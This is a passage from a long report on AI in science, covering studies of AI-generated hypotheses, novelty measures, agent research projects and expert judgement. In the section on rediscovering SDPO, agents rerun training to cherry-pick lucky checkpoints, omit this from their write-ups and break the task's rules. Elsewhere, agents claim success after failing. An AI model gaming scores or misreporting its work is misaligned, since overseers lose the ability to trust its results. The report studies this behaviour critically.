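| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than those for the human ideas on every measure, and the AI's advantage disappeared. Human ideas finished slightly ahead, but with only 19 human ideas and 24 AI ideas, the final difference could easily be chance. The difference becomes significant on most measures if each of the 181 reviews counts separately, but reviews of the same project are not independent evidence about whose ideas are better. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that an attractive proposal is a poor guide to a good project than that people had better ideas.

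The researchers also wrote their ideas on request in ten days, so these may not have been their best. A bigger limitation now is that the AI ideas came from a model released in June 2024. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a September review, found no later results for either test, so nobody knows whether current models' ideas would do better.

### The hypotheses that AI leaves out

A much larger study asked scientists to assess ideas about their own work. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, collected 121,640 preprints, which are papers posted online before journal publication. Most were in biology and medicine, and the rest were in chemistry and social science. For each paper, a language model extracted the puzzle the authors wanted to solve, the background facts and the authors' own hypotheses. The team discarded cases in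 which the puzzle or background revealed those hypotheses. It then gave the puzzle and background to 26 language models and asked each for as many hypotheses as the authors had proposed.

The team sent each author five of the resulting hypotheses and asked them to rate, from 1 to 9, how novel each one was, how feasible it would be to test, how likely it was to be true, and how willing they would be to pursue it. In all, 6,749 scientists took part. After removing careless responses, the team had 25,139 sets of ratings from 5,259 of them.

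People and AI differed most clearly in how often they proposed null hypotheses. Suppose most doctors expect a certain vitamin to slow memory loss. A null hypothesis, in the sense used here, would be that it makes no difference. (Statisticians also use the term for the default assumption in a test, which researchers often hope to reject.) The authors had proposed one in only 0.8% of papers, but every model proposed them far less often. For 90.6% of the papers whose authors had proposed one, none of the models did. Giving the models more of the paper didn't close the gap, and systems that could search the web rarely proposed one either.

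One likely reason models propose few null hypotheses is that scientists seldom publish their failures to find an effect, so the training data contains little about them. Training models to please people may also contribute, because people may prefer agreement that an effect exists. But models without that training did not consistently propose more null hypotheses, which counts against the second explanation.

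A model that never proposed a null hypothesis would differ from people in this respect on fewer than one paper in a hundred. The human researchers also had an unfair advantage, as Bao and colleagues acknowledge, because they could draw on preliminary results. It is easier to propose that a vitamin has no effect after early results have shown none. Still, a rare kind of hypothesis can be important. Relativity, for example, depends on the claim that no experiment can reveal whether someone is at rest or moving steadily, and many physicists had expected to find such an experiment.

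The study can't show whose hypotheses were better overall, because the scientists rated only AI hypotheses and knew that AI had written them. Among these, they preferred hypotheses that resembled their own, and the probability that a hypothesis was true affected their willingness to pursue it about two and a half times as much as its novelty did. Highly cited scientists were less willing than others to pursue the AI's hypotheses, although they rated them no lower.

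Null claims may already be getting rarer in the literature. Bao and colleagues examined 39 million papers in medicine and social science and counted the abstracts that contained no null statement. The share of such abstracts had been falling for years, but it rose after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The timing suggests that AI may have contributed, but the team doesn't know which authors used AI to choose their questions. They also had a language model polish 100,000 older abstracts, and the proportion of null statements stayed the same, so AI editing alone is unlikely to explain the rise.

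### Why measures of novelty disagree with experts

Nobody can read thousands of ideas and judge how much they differ, so researchers usually turn each idea into an embedding. This is a long list of numbers that a neural network produces from a text, and texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity between two lists, a and b, is the cosine of the angle between them:

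similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

To find a · b, multiply the first numbers in the two lists together, do the same with the second numbers, and so on, then add the results. The length |a| is the square root of a · a. The similarity is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

By this kind of measure, Bao and colleagues found that 19 models that answer straight away produced very similar hypotheses. The other seven, reasoning models that work through a problem in writing before they answer, produced more varied hypotheses, whose spread did not differ significantly from that of the human authors' hypotheses. This is an important exception to the common complaint that AI ideas are all the same.

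But the distance between two texts can be larger or smaller than the difference between their ideas. Suppose the original hypothesis is "The vitamin slows memory loss." "Habitual ingestion of the compound attenuates mnemonic decline" expresses the same idea, but would score high on a measure that counts unfamiliar sequences of words. "The vitamin does not slow memory loss" contradicts the original in nearly the same words. Other measures rate a text as novel if a language model gives it a low probability, so gibberish would score as extremely novel.

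Bao and colleagues tested such measures on 5,000 pairs of hypotheses, with both hypotheses in a pair rated by the same scientist. They checked how often each measure picked the hypothesis the scientist rated more novel. Counts of unfamiliar word sequences, distances between embeddings and low probabilities all performed close to chance. So did language models that scored each hypothesis separately, because they gave nearly everything a similar, fairly favourable score. Language models that compared the two hypotheses directly agreed with the scientist 53% to 61% of the time, but rewording the question without changing its meaning could change their answers.

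Part of the problem is that experts disagree. At 46 conferences, independent reviewers agreed on which of two papers was better only 61% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Scientists in the survey also rated a hypothesis as less novel the more it resembled their own, and a general measure can't account for each scientist's own ideas. Even so, the ratings were not just noise, because a model that the team trained on them predicted the scientists' preferences much better than the standard measures did.

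AI judges are also biased towards AI hypotheses. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave AI hypotheses an average of 6.67 for novelty and the authors' own hypotheses 4.36, and DeepSeek R1 also favoured the AI's. The experts' ratings don't support such a gap. A developer who used such a judge to compare people with AI would conclude that AI was ahead.

An embedding can show that two texts share a theme, but not whether they contain the same insight, so embeddings are limited evidence for claims that AI's ideas are too similar. More convincing evidence would come from people and models making definite predictions, some of which turn out to be wrong.

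### Being wrong in different ways

Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building*, ran a test of this kind in social science. They asked 13 professors, 60 doctoral students and 25 language models to predict which academic papers discuss racial inequality and which discuss gender inequality. Everyone saw the same list of 13 features of a paper, including its discipline and the estimated share of women among its authors. They chose the five they thought most predictive, said whether each would make the topic more or less likely, and wrote a theory to explain why. They also chose three pairs of features they expected to matter in combination, out of 78 possible pairs.

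The team compared the answers with a statistical analysis of tens of thousands of papers. It recorded each contributor's prediction as a list of 13 numbers, one per feature: 1 if the contributor said the feature makes the topic more likely, −1 if less likely, and 0 if they didn't choose it. The score was the similarity between this list and the correct one, so a contributor gained a fifth of a point for each correct feature with the right direction and lost a fifth for each one with the wrong direction. For racial inequality, the average person scored 0.411 and the average model 0.416, both about two features better than random guessing.

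Li and colleagues then averaged each group's predictions and scored the result. The aggregation gain is this score minus the members' average score. For example, suppose there are four features, A to D, and the correct answer is A and B. One person picks A and C, and another picks B and D. Each gets one of the two features right and scores 0.5. Their average prediction gives each of the four features a weight of ½ and scores 1/√2, or about 0.71, so the gain is 0.21. If both people had picked A and C, their average prediction would have been the same as their individual ones, and the gain would have been zero.

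With this scoring method, the pooled score depends on just two things:

pooled score = average score / √s

Here s is the average similarity between members' predictions, including each prediction's similarity of 1 with itself. For racial inequality, s is about 0.496 for the people and 0.767 for the models. The people's pooled score was therefore 0.411/√0.496 = 0.584, and the models' was 0.416/√0.767 = 0.475. Individually, the people and the models were almost equally accurate, but pooling added 0.173 to the people's score and only 0.059 to the models' because the people's predictions varied more.

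The other tasks were less favourable to people:

| Task | Average person | People pooled | Average model | Models pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racial inequality, single features | 0.411 | 0.584 | 0.416 | 0.475 |
| Gender inequality, single features | 0.578 | 0.731 | 0.624 | 0.693 |
| Racial inequality, pairs | 0.128 | 0.348 | 0.400 | 0.528 |
| Gender inequality, pairs | −0.005 | −0.009 | −0.013 | −0.017 |

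The typical model did significantly better than the typical person on two of the four tasks, and on pairs for racial inequality its score was three times as high. The human group was significantly ahead only on single features for racial inequality. That lead didn't depend on having more people, since it remained when the team compared groups of equal size. The last row shows that disagreement alone doesn't help a group. People's predictions there varied a great deal but contained almost no correct information to pool.

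Pooling also can't correct a mistake that nearly everyone makes. The share of women among a paper's authors was one of the best predictors of whether the paper discussed racial inequality, yet only 18 of the 98 contributors chose it. Both people and models tended to treat facts about gender as relevant only to gender inequality.

The written theories differed more than the predictions did. Expert raters who didn't know the source preferred the AI's theories, which were more than twice as long and included more causes and hidden factors. But more complicated theories were not associated with better predictions, so part of their appeal was unrelated to how well they predicted. By the embedding measure, at least 92% of the explanations the models gave before seeing the results fell in a single tight cluster, compared with fewer than 18% of the people's.

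After seeing the results, people and models could both revise their theories. The models changed theirs 42% more than people did. People made bigger changes when their predictions had been worse, but the size of the models' changes had little to do with how wrong their predictions had been. Li and colleagues suggest that the models may simply have been writing a new answer to a longer prompt.

This was one exercise on one subject, and most of the people were doctoral students, who were not required to specialize in inequality. They spent an average of 2.7 hours on the survey, far less than a social scientist would spend on a theory for publication. The fixed list of features may also have suited models better than people. On the hardest task, pairs for gender inequality, the 17 people who had published on the topic scored 0.118, while the others scored −0.042. This suggests that expertise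 may help most when a problem is difficult, but it was an isolated result from a small group.

### New methods, old questions

*AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* studied variety on a larger scale. Its first version used four agent systems and six language models to produce 37,802 ideas about AI and machine learning, starting from small sets of existing papers. The researchers compared these ideas with human papers from the same areas and with later human work that built on the same starting papers. The AI ideas were substantially more concentrated than the human papers and stayed closer to the starting papers.

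The study later grew to 219,655 ideas in 12 fields, with much the same result. The agents mostly found new ways to answer existing questions. About 90% of the AI ideas included a method missing from the starting papers, but only about 10% included a question missing from them.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to AI. The agents began with five papers, whereas the people who wrote the follow-up work had probably read hundreds and spent months on their projects. Several of the language models were also small and freely available. The results also depend on automatic measures, which are better at detecting a shared topic than a shared insight.

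In another experiment, agents could carry out their own ideas over twelve weeks. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes the project, led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of the research website alphaXiv. The 936 agents belonged to 35 laboratories run by people, who provided computers, budgets and topics but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. The agents wrote 936 studies, mostly experiments on small language models, and reviewed each other's work. They also exchanged about 9,500 messages in chat rooms they set up themselves.

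Two Gemini models compared 202 of the studies with similar human preprints, with authorship hidden. On a ten-point scale, the agents' studies scored 2.01 points higher for experimental rigour and 2.08 higher for claiming no more than their evidence supported. They scored 0.39 lower for novelty and 0.30 lower for significance. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reported that the agents were more rigorous than people. The agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured system for repeating experiments. Studies from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human preprints.

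A second comparison found a much bigger gap in new ideas. It concerned continual learning, the problem of teaching an AI system new things without making it forget old ones:

| Share of papers that | Agents (125 studies) | People (166 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced a new concept, such as a method or a way of posing the problem | 20% | 90% |
| Proposed a fix that beat the strongest existing method | 11% | 76% |

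Most of the agents' studies diagnosed a problem in a test they had built themselves and then stopped. But the human papers, unlike the agents' studies, had all been accepted at major conferences, where reviewers look for new methods and reject many papers that lack them. This selection probably explains part of the gap, though the gap seems too large for it to explain everything. The novelty scores from the Gemini models are weaker evidence in either direction. The team tried 21 other set-ups in which an AI judge read only the text of a paper, and every one failed a basic check using scrambled words.

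The agents often reported failure. Only 22.6% of their studies found support for the main hypothesis, and the agents cited negative results as often as positive ones once both earned the same credit. Bao and colleagues found that models rarely propose in advance that an effect is absent, but that is different from reporting that an effect failed to appear. The agents also drew overly strong conclusions from null results. Of 552 abstracts with such results, 68% treated the lack of a significant effect as proof that there was no effect, even though the experiment might have been too small to detect one.

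### Ten laboratories and one idea

A field can suffer when its researchers pursue similar ideas, even if every idea is good. Suppose ten laboratories are looking for a treatment, and each pursues an approach with a 20% chance of working. If the approaches are unrelated, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If all ten pursue the same approach, and it works for all of them or none, the chance is 20%. On average, two laboratories succeed in both cases, so assessing the laboratories one at a time would not reveal the difference.

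The field might do better with worse ideas if they are more varied. Ten unrelated approaches that each have a 5% chance of working give a 40% chance of at least one success. Ten copies of the better approach give only a 20% chance, because they all succeed or fail together. This is a more exact version of Ottino and Uzzi's case for divergent paths.

Variety matters less when a problem has a single correct answer and a reliable way to recognise it. For example, two AI systems produced the same central design for the unit distance problem, and the overlap did no harm. Li and colleagues think variety is more valuable in subjects such as social science, where several theories may be worth having and researchers can easily settle too early on a merely decent one.

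A scientist who uses AI may have no reason to notice the loss of variety. The analysis of 41 million papers that linked AI to a narrower range of topics also found large benefits for individual scientists. Huxiu's *AI for Science最难学会的，是换一个问题* (2026) reports that those who used AI tools published more, received more citations and became project leaders sooner, while interaction between scientists fell by 22%. Each scientist could be making a sensible choice by working where AI helps most, which is often where data are plentiful, but together these choices would still narrow the range of topics that science covers.

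Researchers also converge on the same ideas without AI. *Study of 7.2 million papers* (Popular AI, 2026) describes research on computer science papers from 1990 to 2025 suggesting that a major breakthrough can draw so much attention to the winning approach that fewer alternatives remain for the next breakthrough. The recent example is the design behind today's language models. AI should therefore be compared with a human community that also follows fashions, and it could make those fashions stronger.

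### Can developers make AI's ideas more varied?

The simplest way to get more varied ideas from an AI is to ask for more of them and forbid repetition, but this worked badly in a 2024 study by Si and colleagues. They had their system generate 4,000 short ideas on each topic, showed it the titles of its earlier ideas, and told it not to repeat them. After they removed near-duplicates, about 5% were left, or roughly 200 per topic.

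Using different models should help more, but perhaps not by much. Statisticians have a simple formula for the error that remains after averaging n estimates. If each has an error variance of 1 and any two errors have a correlation of r, the variance of the average is

r + (1 − r)/n

If estimates have errors with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5, averaging 25 of them leaves a variance of 0.52, and averaging a million leaves 0.50, the same as averaging two independent estimates. Li and colleagues tested 25 separate models, and nearly all the models' theories fell into one cluster, perhaps because developers train their models on much of the same text. In a simulation by Bao and colleagues, AI speeds up research but makes errors more alike. The simulated field learned most with a moderate amount of AI, though they offer this as an illustration of what could happen, not as evidence that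 it will.

Reasoning seems to be the most promising change so far, since it brought the models in Bao's study level with human authors. This doesn't quite contradict Li and colleagues' results, because each preprint had only one team of authors, and so Bao's study could not show how much 73 different people would have disagreed about a single puzzle. Reasoning models may therefore match the variety of one team's approach to each of many problems but still fall short of the variety in a whole community working on one problem.

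The way developers organize agents also affects how varied their ideas are. In controlled trials during the twelve-week project, agents that could see each other's scores converged on an early leader instead of exploring. Hiding the scores would be an easy fix. Developers can also give agents opposite assumptions, as OpenAI did with Navier–Stokes. Requiring one agent in every group to assume that the expected effect is absent might produce more null hypotheses. Bao and colleagues doubt that prompting will be enough, but their evidence concerns judging. When they encouraged AI judges to use extreme scores, the judges' ratings spread out only slightly.

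Developers could also reward difference directly. Li and colleagues propose rewarding contributors both for accurate predictions and for theories unlike everyone else's. Without the accuracy requirement, the reward for difference would encourage nonsense, as it can in novelty search. They also predict, though nobody has yet tested it, that several people working with one strong model would do better than a team of only people, only AI, or one person and many models.

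## Can AI agents carry out open-ended research?

A research project involves many decisions after the first idea, because that idea often fails. In the molecular biology laboratories that Dunbar observed, more than half of the results contradicted the scientists' predictions. Each time, they had to decide whether to repeat the experiment, redesign it or drop the hypothesis. AI agents can now work for days without help, so researchers have begun giving them whole projects to see how well the agents make such decisions.

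### Early attempts

Ding and Li (2025), in *Generative AI lacks the human creativity to achieve scientific discovery from scratch*, had GPT-4 try to repeat a Nobel Prize-winning discovery in a simulated genetics laboratory. The model proposed hypotheses, chose experiments and interpreted the results. Ding and Li concluded that it could make small advances but could not produce a truly original hypothesis or spot an anomaly in its results. It was also far too confident that it had succeeded. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the experiment is weak evidence of what AI can do now, but people who tested much better models in 2026 made some of the same complaints.

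In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) used a chain of six agents to attempt four machine learning papers from start to finish. Three attempts failed while the agents were building or evaluating the method. The fourth produced a paper that was accepted at Agents4Science 2025, an experimental conference that required every paper to have an AI system as its first author. The agents tended to drift from the planned method when the coding became difficult, lose track of earlier decisions, and claim success when they had plainly failed.

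*ResearchGym* (2026), a set of research tasks for agents, revealed similar weaknesses, including impatience and overconfidence in weak hypotheses. In one run, an agent beat the method from a paper that a leading machine learning conference had highlighted in 2025, but the agents could not reliably do nearly as well.

### Six days on an unpublished question

By the summer of 2026, agents were good enough at engineering to complete a whole project, but their work was hard to grade. A fixed score would make the project a verifiable problem instead of an open-ended one. Blind peer review avoids this but is unreliable. When NeurIPS, another leading machine learning conference, had two committees review the same papers, the results implied that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and mention only the ones that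 are accepted.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tried a different method, which they call a shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the central question of a human-written paper that wasn't yet public, then asked the paper's authors to grade the agent's answer. The agent couldn't look up the findings, and the graders had already spent months on the question. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, team members Kapoor and Narayanan credit the idea to colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute.

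One question was about the "personas" of language models, meaning their stable habits of behaviour. The agent had to find out whether people can separate a persona into traits and adjust each one by changing the model's internal numbers. The other was about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data such as patient records. If a hospital starts to see different patients, the model may become less accurate without anyone noticing, because the true outcomes arrive much later. The agent had to design an alarm that would go off when accuracy fell but not when the data changed harmlessly. It also had to use a special feature of how models like TabPFN work.

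Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, including a one-day extension. It had $3,000 to spend on the model, further credit for the processors that ran its experiments, and full web access. It could send drafts to a copy of the model acting as a conference reviewer and to three outside AI reviewing tools. People fixed one software bug, granted the extension and asked for a more readable rewrite, but they did none of the research.

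The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset their papers. Before the test, eleven collaborators answered a question about likely failures, and nine of them expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

The graders nevertheless rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), the personas paper scored 2 and the TabPFN paper scored 1. The graders were impressed by the literature reviews and found the agents' opening hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ones, but most of the problems arose after these early stages.

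### What the agents did with negative results

Each agent started with its most ambitious hypotheses, tested them on small sets of artificial or hand-picked data, and dropped them when the results were poor, so it ended up with its weakest ideas. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours. It had more than 100 hours left but never tried a fundamentally different approach.

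A small test is a poor reason to discard a hypothesis. Suppose a new method really would raise a success rate from 50% to 60%, and a researcher starts by giving it an even chance of working. She compares it with the old method, using the usual statistical threshold, which a useless method passes 5% of the time. If she gets a negative result, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the method works after all:

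| Cases tried with each method | Chance of detecting a real improvement | Probability that the method works, after a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | about 10% | 49% |
| 390 | about 80% | 17% |

The agents drew firm conclusions from tests that were too small to support them. A negative result from 20 cases should barely change a researcher's mind. When the TabPFN agent's first few signals failed, it wrote a paper arguing that no alarm based on the model's inner workings could do better than ordinary alarms. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this a "huge leap". The agents in the twelve-week alphaXiv project made much the same mistake in most of the abstracts that reported null results.

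Across fifteen rounds of revision, the AI reviewer that the agents consulted never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. Its reviews listed the most serious objections, such as the use of hand-picked data, among many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. The agents narrowed their claims and added caveats, when a researcher might have designed a stronger test or started again. David Africa, who graded the personas paper, wrote that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

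Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that either agent had hidden or misrepresented an experiment to make its paper more impressive. The personas agent ran a fair comparison with a rival method and dropped its paper's main claim when the results overturned it.

The researchers disagree about what caused the failures. Some blame a lack of creativity, some blame poor judgement, and others think the agents settled on a view early and failed to revise it. The instructions may have contributed, because the agents had to deliver a paper and could not report that they had made no progress. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN project with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, running in its developer's own program. This agent found better data, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, ran experiments that were too small, and made no new contribution.

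Two projects are a small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. The most important missing comparison is with people working under the same conditions. The original researchers had months and far more computing power, and leading conferences reject most papers that people write. A good researcher who was new to the question might also have failed to produce an acceptable paper in six days, but probably wouldn't have given up on every approach on the first day.

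### Rediscovering a training method

A second test had a definite target. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe how the research group Epoch AI asked agents to match a recent human invention they had never seen. The invention, called SDPO, is a way of training a language model in which the model teaches itself from its own earlier mistakes. Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 a strong existing method to improve on, 3,000 hours of processor time each and no internet access. It measured success as a share of the human method's gain:

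share of gain = (new score − existing score) / (SDPO's score − existing score)

For example, if the existing method scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, a new method that scored 51.5 would have achieved 15% of SDPO's gain.

On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35%. But it made training much slower, and part of its gain came from changes the task's rules didn't allow. Correcting for both, Epoch reduced the figure to 15%, and even that seems to have come from copying methods Sol already knew. Fable 5 made no real improvement, achieving 2% according to Owen's full report of the same name (2026).

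Both models had rerun nearly identical training several times and benefited from the luckiest results. If a useless method's scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model during training). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. This is very different from the honesty that Kirgis and colleagues found. One possible reason is that Epoch's agents were trying to raise a score and could do so without discovering anything.

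There are two reasons to be cautious about these percentages. First, Kirgis and colleagues left Fable 5 out of their own experiments because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. If the same limits affected Epoch's test, 2% may understate what the model could do without them. Second, Epoch chose SDPO because it had worked. Many human researchers were trying to improve training at the time and did not invent it, so a typical research team given the same budget might also have fallen well short.

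Epoch later tried the task on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. It never mentioned SDPO when describing its work, but it had searched the starting code for the method's name. A high score from such a model is weak evidence of invention, because the model may have remembered the answer.

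The low scores are more informative because they show that the agents had trouble making a good idea work, as well as trouble having one. Fable 5.1 began to build SDPO but abandoned it after several disappointing experiments. No model matched the original result, even when Epoch supplied the paper. Fable 5.1 gave up much as the TabPFN agent did, except that this time the idea was known to be good.

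### Do agents change their minds?

A finished paper gives only indirect evidence of how an agent reasoned. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara et al., 2026) reports more than 25,000 agent runs on tasks from eight areas of science and examines the reasoning in a sample of them. Some tasks mainly required following a procedure, such as simulating how a material melts, while others required forming and testing hypotheses.

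In one of these, the agent had to identify the metal ions dissolved in an unknown sample. It could add chemicals, heat the sample, and watch for colour changes or solids forming. With three to five common candidates, a textbook routine was enough. With 15 or more, some of which react in similar ways, the agent had to invent experiments that would tell them apart before it ran out of sample. At this level, even the best agent scored below 60%.

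The team used a language model to label each step in the sampled runs as a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence, a judgement, an update or a commitment. It also recorded which steps depended on which others. On 25 runs that people labelled as well, the model and the people agreed about 96% of the time. Several patterns were common:

| What the agent did | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Never updated a belief | 71% |
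| Gathered evidence and carried on without using it | 68% |
| Stated a hypothesis and never tested it | 53% |
| Revised a belief because evidence contradicted it | 26% |
| Tested one hypothesis in several independent ways | 7% |

The 26% figure does not mean that agents ignored three out of four refutations, because agents had nothing to revise when their first hypothesis was right or they were only following a procedure. Nobody gave the same tasks to people, so there is no direct human comparison. Dunbar's scientists usually suspected a mistake first, so being slow to revise a belief can be scientific, but they also followed up most of their surprises. The agents left evidence unused in 60% of runs even on the tasks that depended on testing hypotheses, which is harder to defend than slow revision.

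Ríos-García and colleagues then replayed the opening steps of an earlier successful run to agents before letting them continue. This helped with procedures, but on identifying ions and working out the structure of molecules, agents improved only when they received nearly the whole solution. They also struggled to repeat their successes on those two tasks, where the chance that every attempt would succeed fell below 5% within four to six attempts. For comparison, an agent with a 50% chance of success on each attempt would succeed four times in a row about 6% of the time.

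The team concluded that developers will have to change how they train models, because the program surrounding the model made very little difference. However, the team compared only two fairly simple programs. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes a program that makes the agent keep a register of its hypotheses and tie every change of belief to specific evidence. An ordinary planning agent spent 83% of its steps on tests and none on updating its beliefs, whereas the agent with the register completed the full cycle of hypothesis, test, evidence and revision. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) extends the idea by having the agent list conflicts and gaps in its explanation and use them to generate new hypotheses.

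An agent can follow such a protocol, revising its beliefs on paper, and still draw poor conclusions. The 25,000 runs also used models from 2024 and 2025 (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the freely available GPT-OSS-120B). GPT-6 Astra has since worked out the rules of unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games by checking its predictions and revising them, without being told how, so it is doubtful that the same percentages would hold for the models of late 2026.

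### Enzymes and a robotic laboratory

AI has had more impressive successes in biology, although it needs people or robots to handle the experiments. Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that its agents had unexpectedly found a group of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, associated with a series of repeated DNA sequences in viruses that infect bacteria. CRISPR, the bacterial system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool, was also first noticed as an odd series of repeats.

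Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) puts the number of agents at roughly 950. Anthropic says they worked "with only high-level direction from our scientists", but people decided to search DNA data for undescribed protein families, trained Claude in biology, built a laboratory and did all the work in it. Even so, if the agents picked this pattern out of a huge amount of data themselves, they noticed something unexpected, and people often count that ability as a human strength.

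Others soon questioned whether the finding was new. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that a specialist at the University of Copenhagen said his team had given Claude its research and that Anthropic's announcement matched it. The team had studied the same enzymes for four years.

The dispute matters more for credit than for ability, unless the team's work reached the agents. If the agents worked independently, they found something that specialists had thought worth years of study, which would be a good result in a shadow evaluation, where unpublished human work serves as the standard. If the team's work did reach them, they may have contributed much less. Outsiders can't tell which is true without knowing what information the agents had, a problem that also arose over Navier–Stokes. It is also too early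 to say how important the finding is, because nobody yet knows what the enzymes do.

OpenAI's work with the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks had a more definite goal, which was to find a cheaper way of making proteins outside living cells. *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes how OpenAI connected its model to Ginkgo's automated laboratory. GPT-5 proposed mixtures of ingredients, software checked that the robots could make them, and the robots ran the reactions and returned the measurements. GPT-5 then used the measurements to plan the next round. Over six rounds the laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures, and the cost of making one test protein fell by 40%.

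People chose the goal, improved the laboratory procedures and looked after the supplies. Each mixture had a measured yield and cost, so the model did not have to decide what counted as success. The project is good evidence that AI can direct physical experiments when each one produces a score, and that robots can remove much of the delay. It is weaker evidence about open-ended research, and a recipe that suits one protein may not suit others. The enzyme search is more relevant to open-ended research because the agents had no score for how interesting an enzyme was, but its value as evidence depends on the answer to the Copenhagen team's complaint.

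### A growing chasm?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, who all worked on the shadow evaluations, see a "growing chasm" between how AI performs on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, 2026). In the year when AI settled some of the most famous questions in mathematics, agents could not write an acceptable conference paper on either of two fairly ordinary questions.

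The way developers train models may explain this. A computer can score a proof or a piece of code almost at once, so a model can practise on millions of them through reinforcement learning. One shadow evaluation took a six-day project and a careful expert review, so nobody could train a model on a million of them. Developers could replace the expert with an AI reviewer if it were reliable. The AI reviewer in the study by Kirgis and colleagues correctly rejected both papers, but the study included no good papers, so it doesn't show whether the reviewer recognised bad work or would have rejected any paper.

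Models continue to improve quickly on tasks that can be scored. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 on making a training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

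People who expect rapid progress reply that reports of what AI can't do go out of date quickly. Most of Trehan and Chopra's attempts broke down during implementation or evaluation, but a few months later the agents in the shadow evaluations could do all the engineering. To support their findings, Kirgis and colleagues cited leading models' failure to improve at a complicated board game, even after 30 attempts with notes on what they had learned. Within months, Ou reported in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that three newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2, do improve substantially over ten games. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that the abilities needed for AI research are becoming harder to measure.

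This reply is strong against anyone who thinks current failures are permanent, but weaker against the claim of a chasm, because the board game has a score and so do most of the tests that models have recently mastered. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan would expect rapid progress on such tests. The newest models still fall short on some messier work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

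The two sides may disagree less than they seem to, because AI could improve at both kinds of task while the gap between them grew. For example, if scores rose from 50 to 90 on verifiable tasks and from 10 to 25 on open-ended tasks, the gap would grow from 40 to 65. To find out whether the gap is growing, researchers would have to measure performance on open-ended research in the same way at different times. The shadow evaluations provide only a starting point. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat them on more papers with newer models, which would be a much better test than another benchmark with a score.

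AI can also speed up research a great deal without completing open-ended projects alone. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half. The plausible range is 1.3 to 3 times, and METR thinks AI's own contribution probably explains most of the acceleration. Kirgis and colleagues accept that progress in AI may not depend on the kind of open-ended research they tested.

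According to the AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published at the end of November 2026, agents at AI companies write code, run experiments and sometimes propose and test their own ideas. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

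## Who is better at judging which ideas will succeed?

One argument for letting people choose which ideas to pursue is that experienced researchers can supposedly tell which ones will work before anyone has tested them. Researchers often call this skill taste, and many are confident they have it. The only way to check is to compare their predictions with what happened.

### When can experts trust their intuition?

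In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein tried to settle a long disagreement among psychologists over how far to trust expert intuition. Klein admired experts. He had studied fire commanders who could tell when a house was likely to collapse, and colleagues in his field had studied nurses who detected infections in newborn babies before blood tests came back positive. Kahneman was more sceptical. As a young army psychologist in Israel, he had interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he knew who would do well, but the training school's results showed that his assessments were almost worthless.

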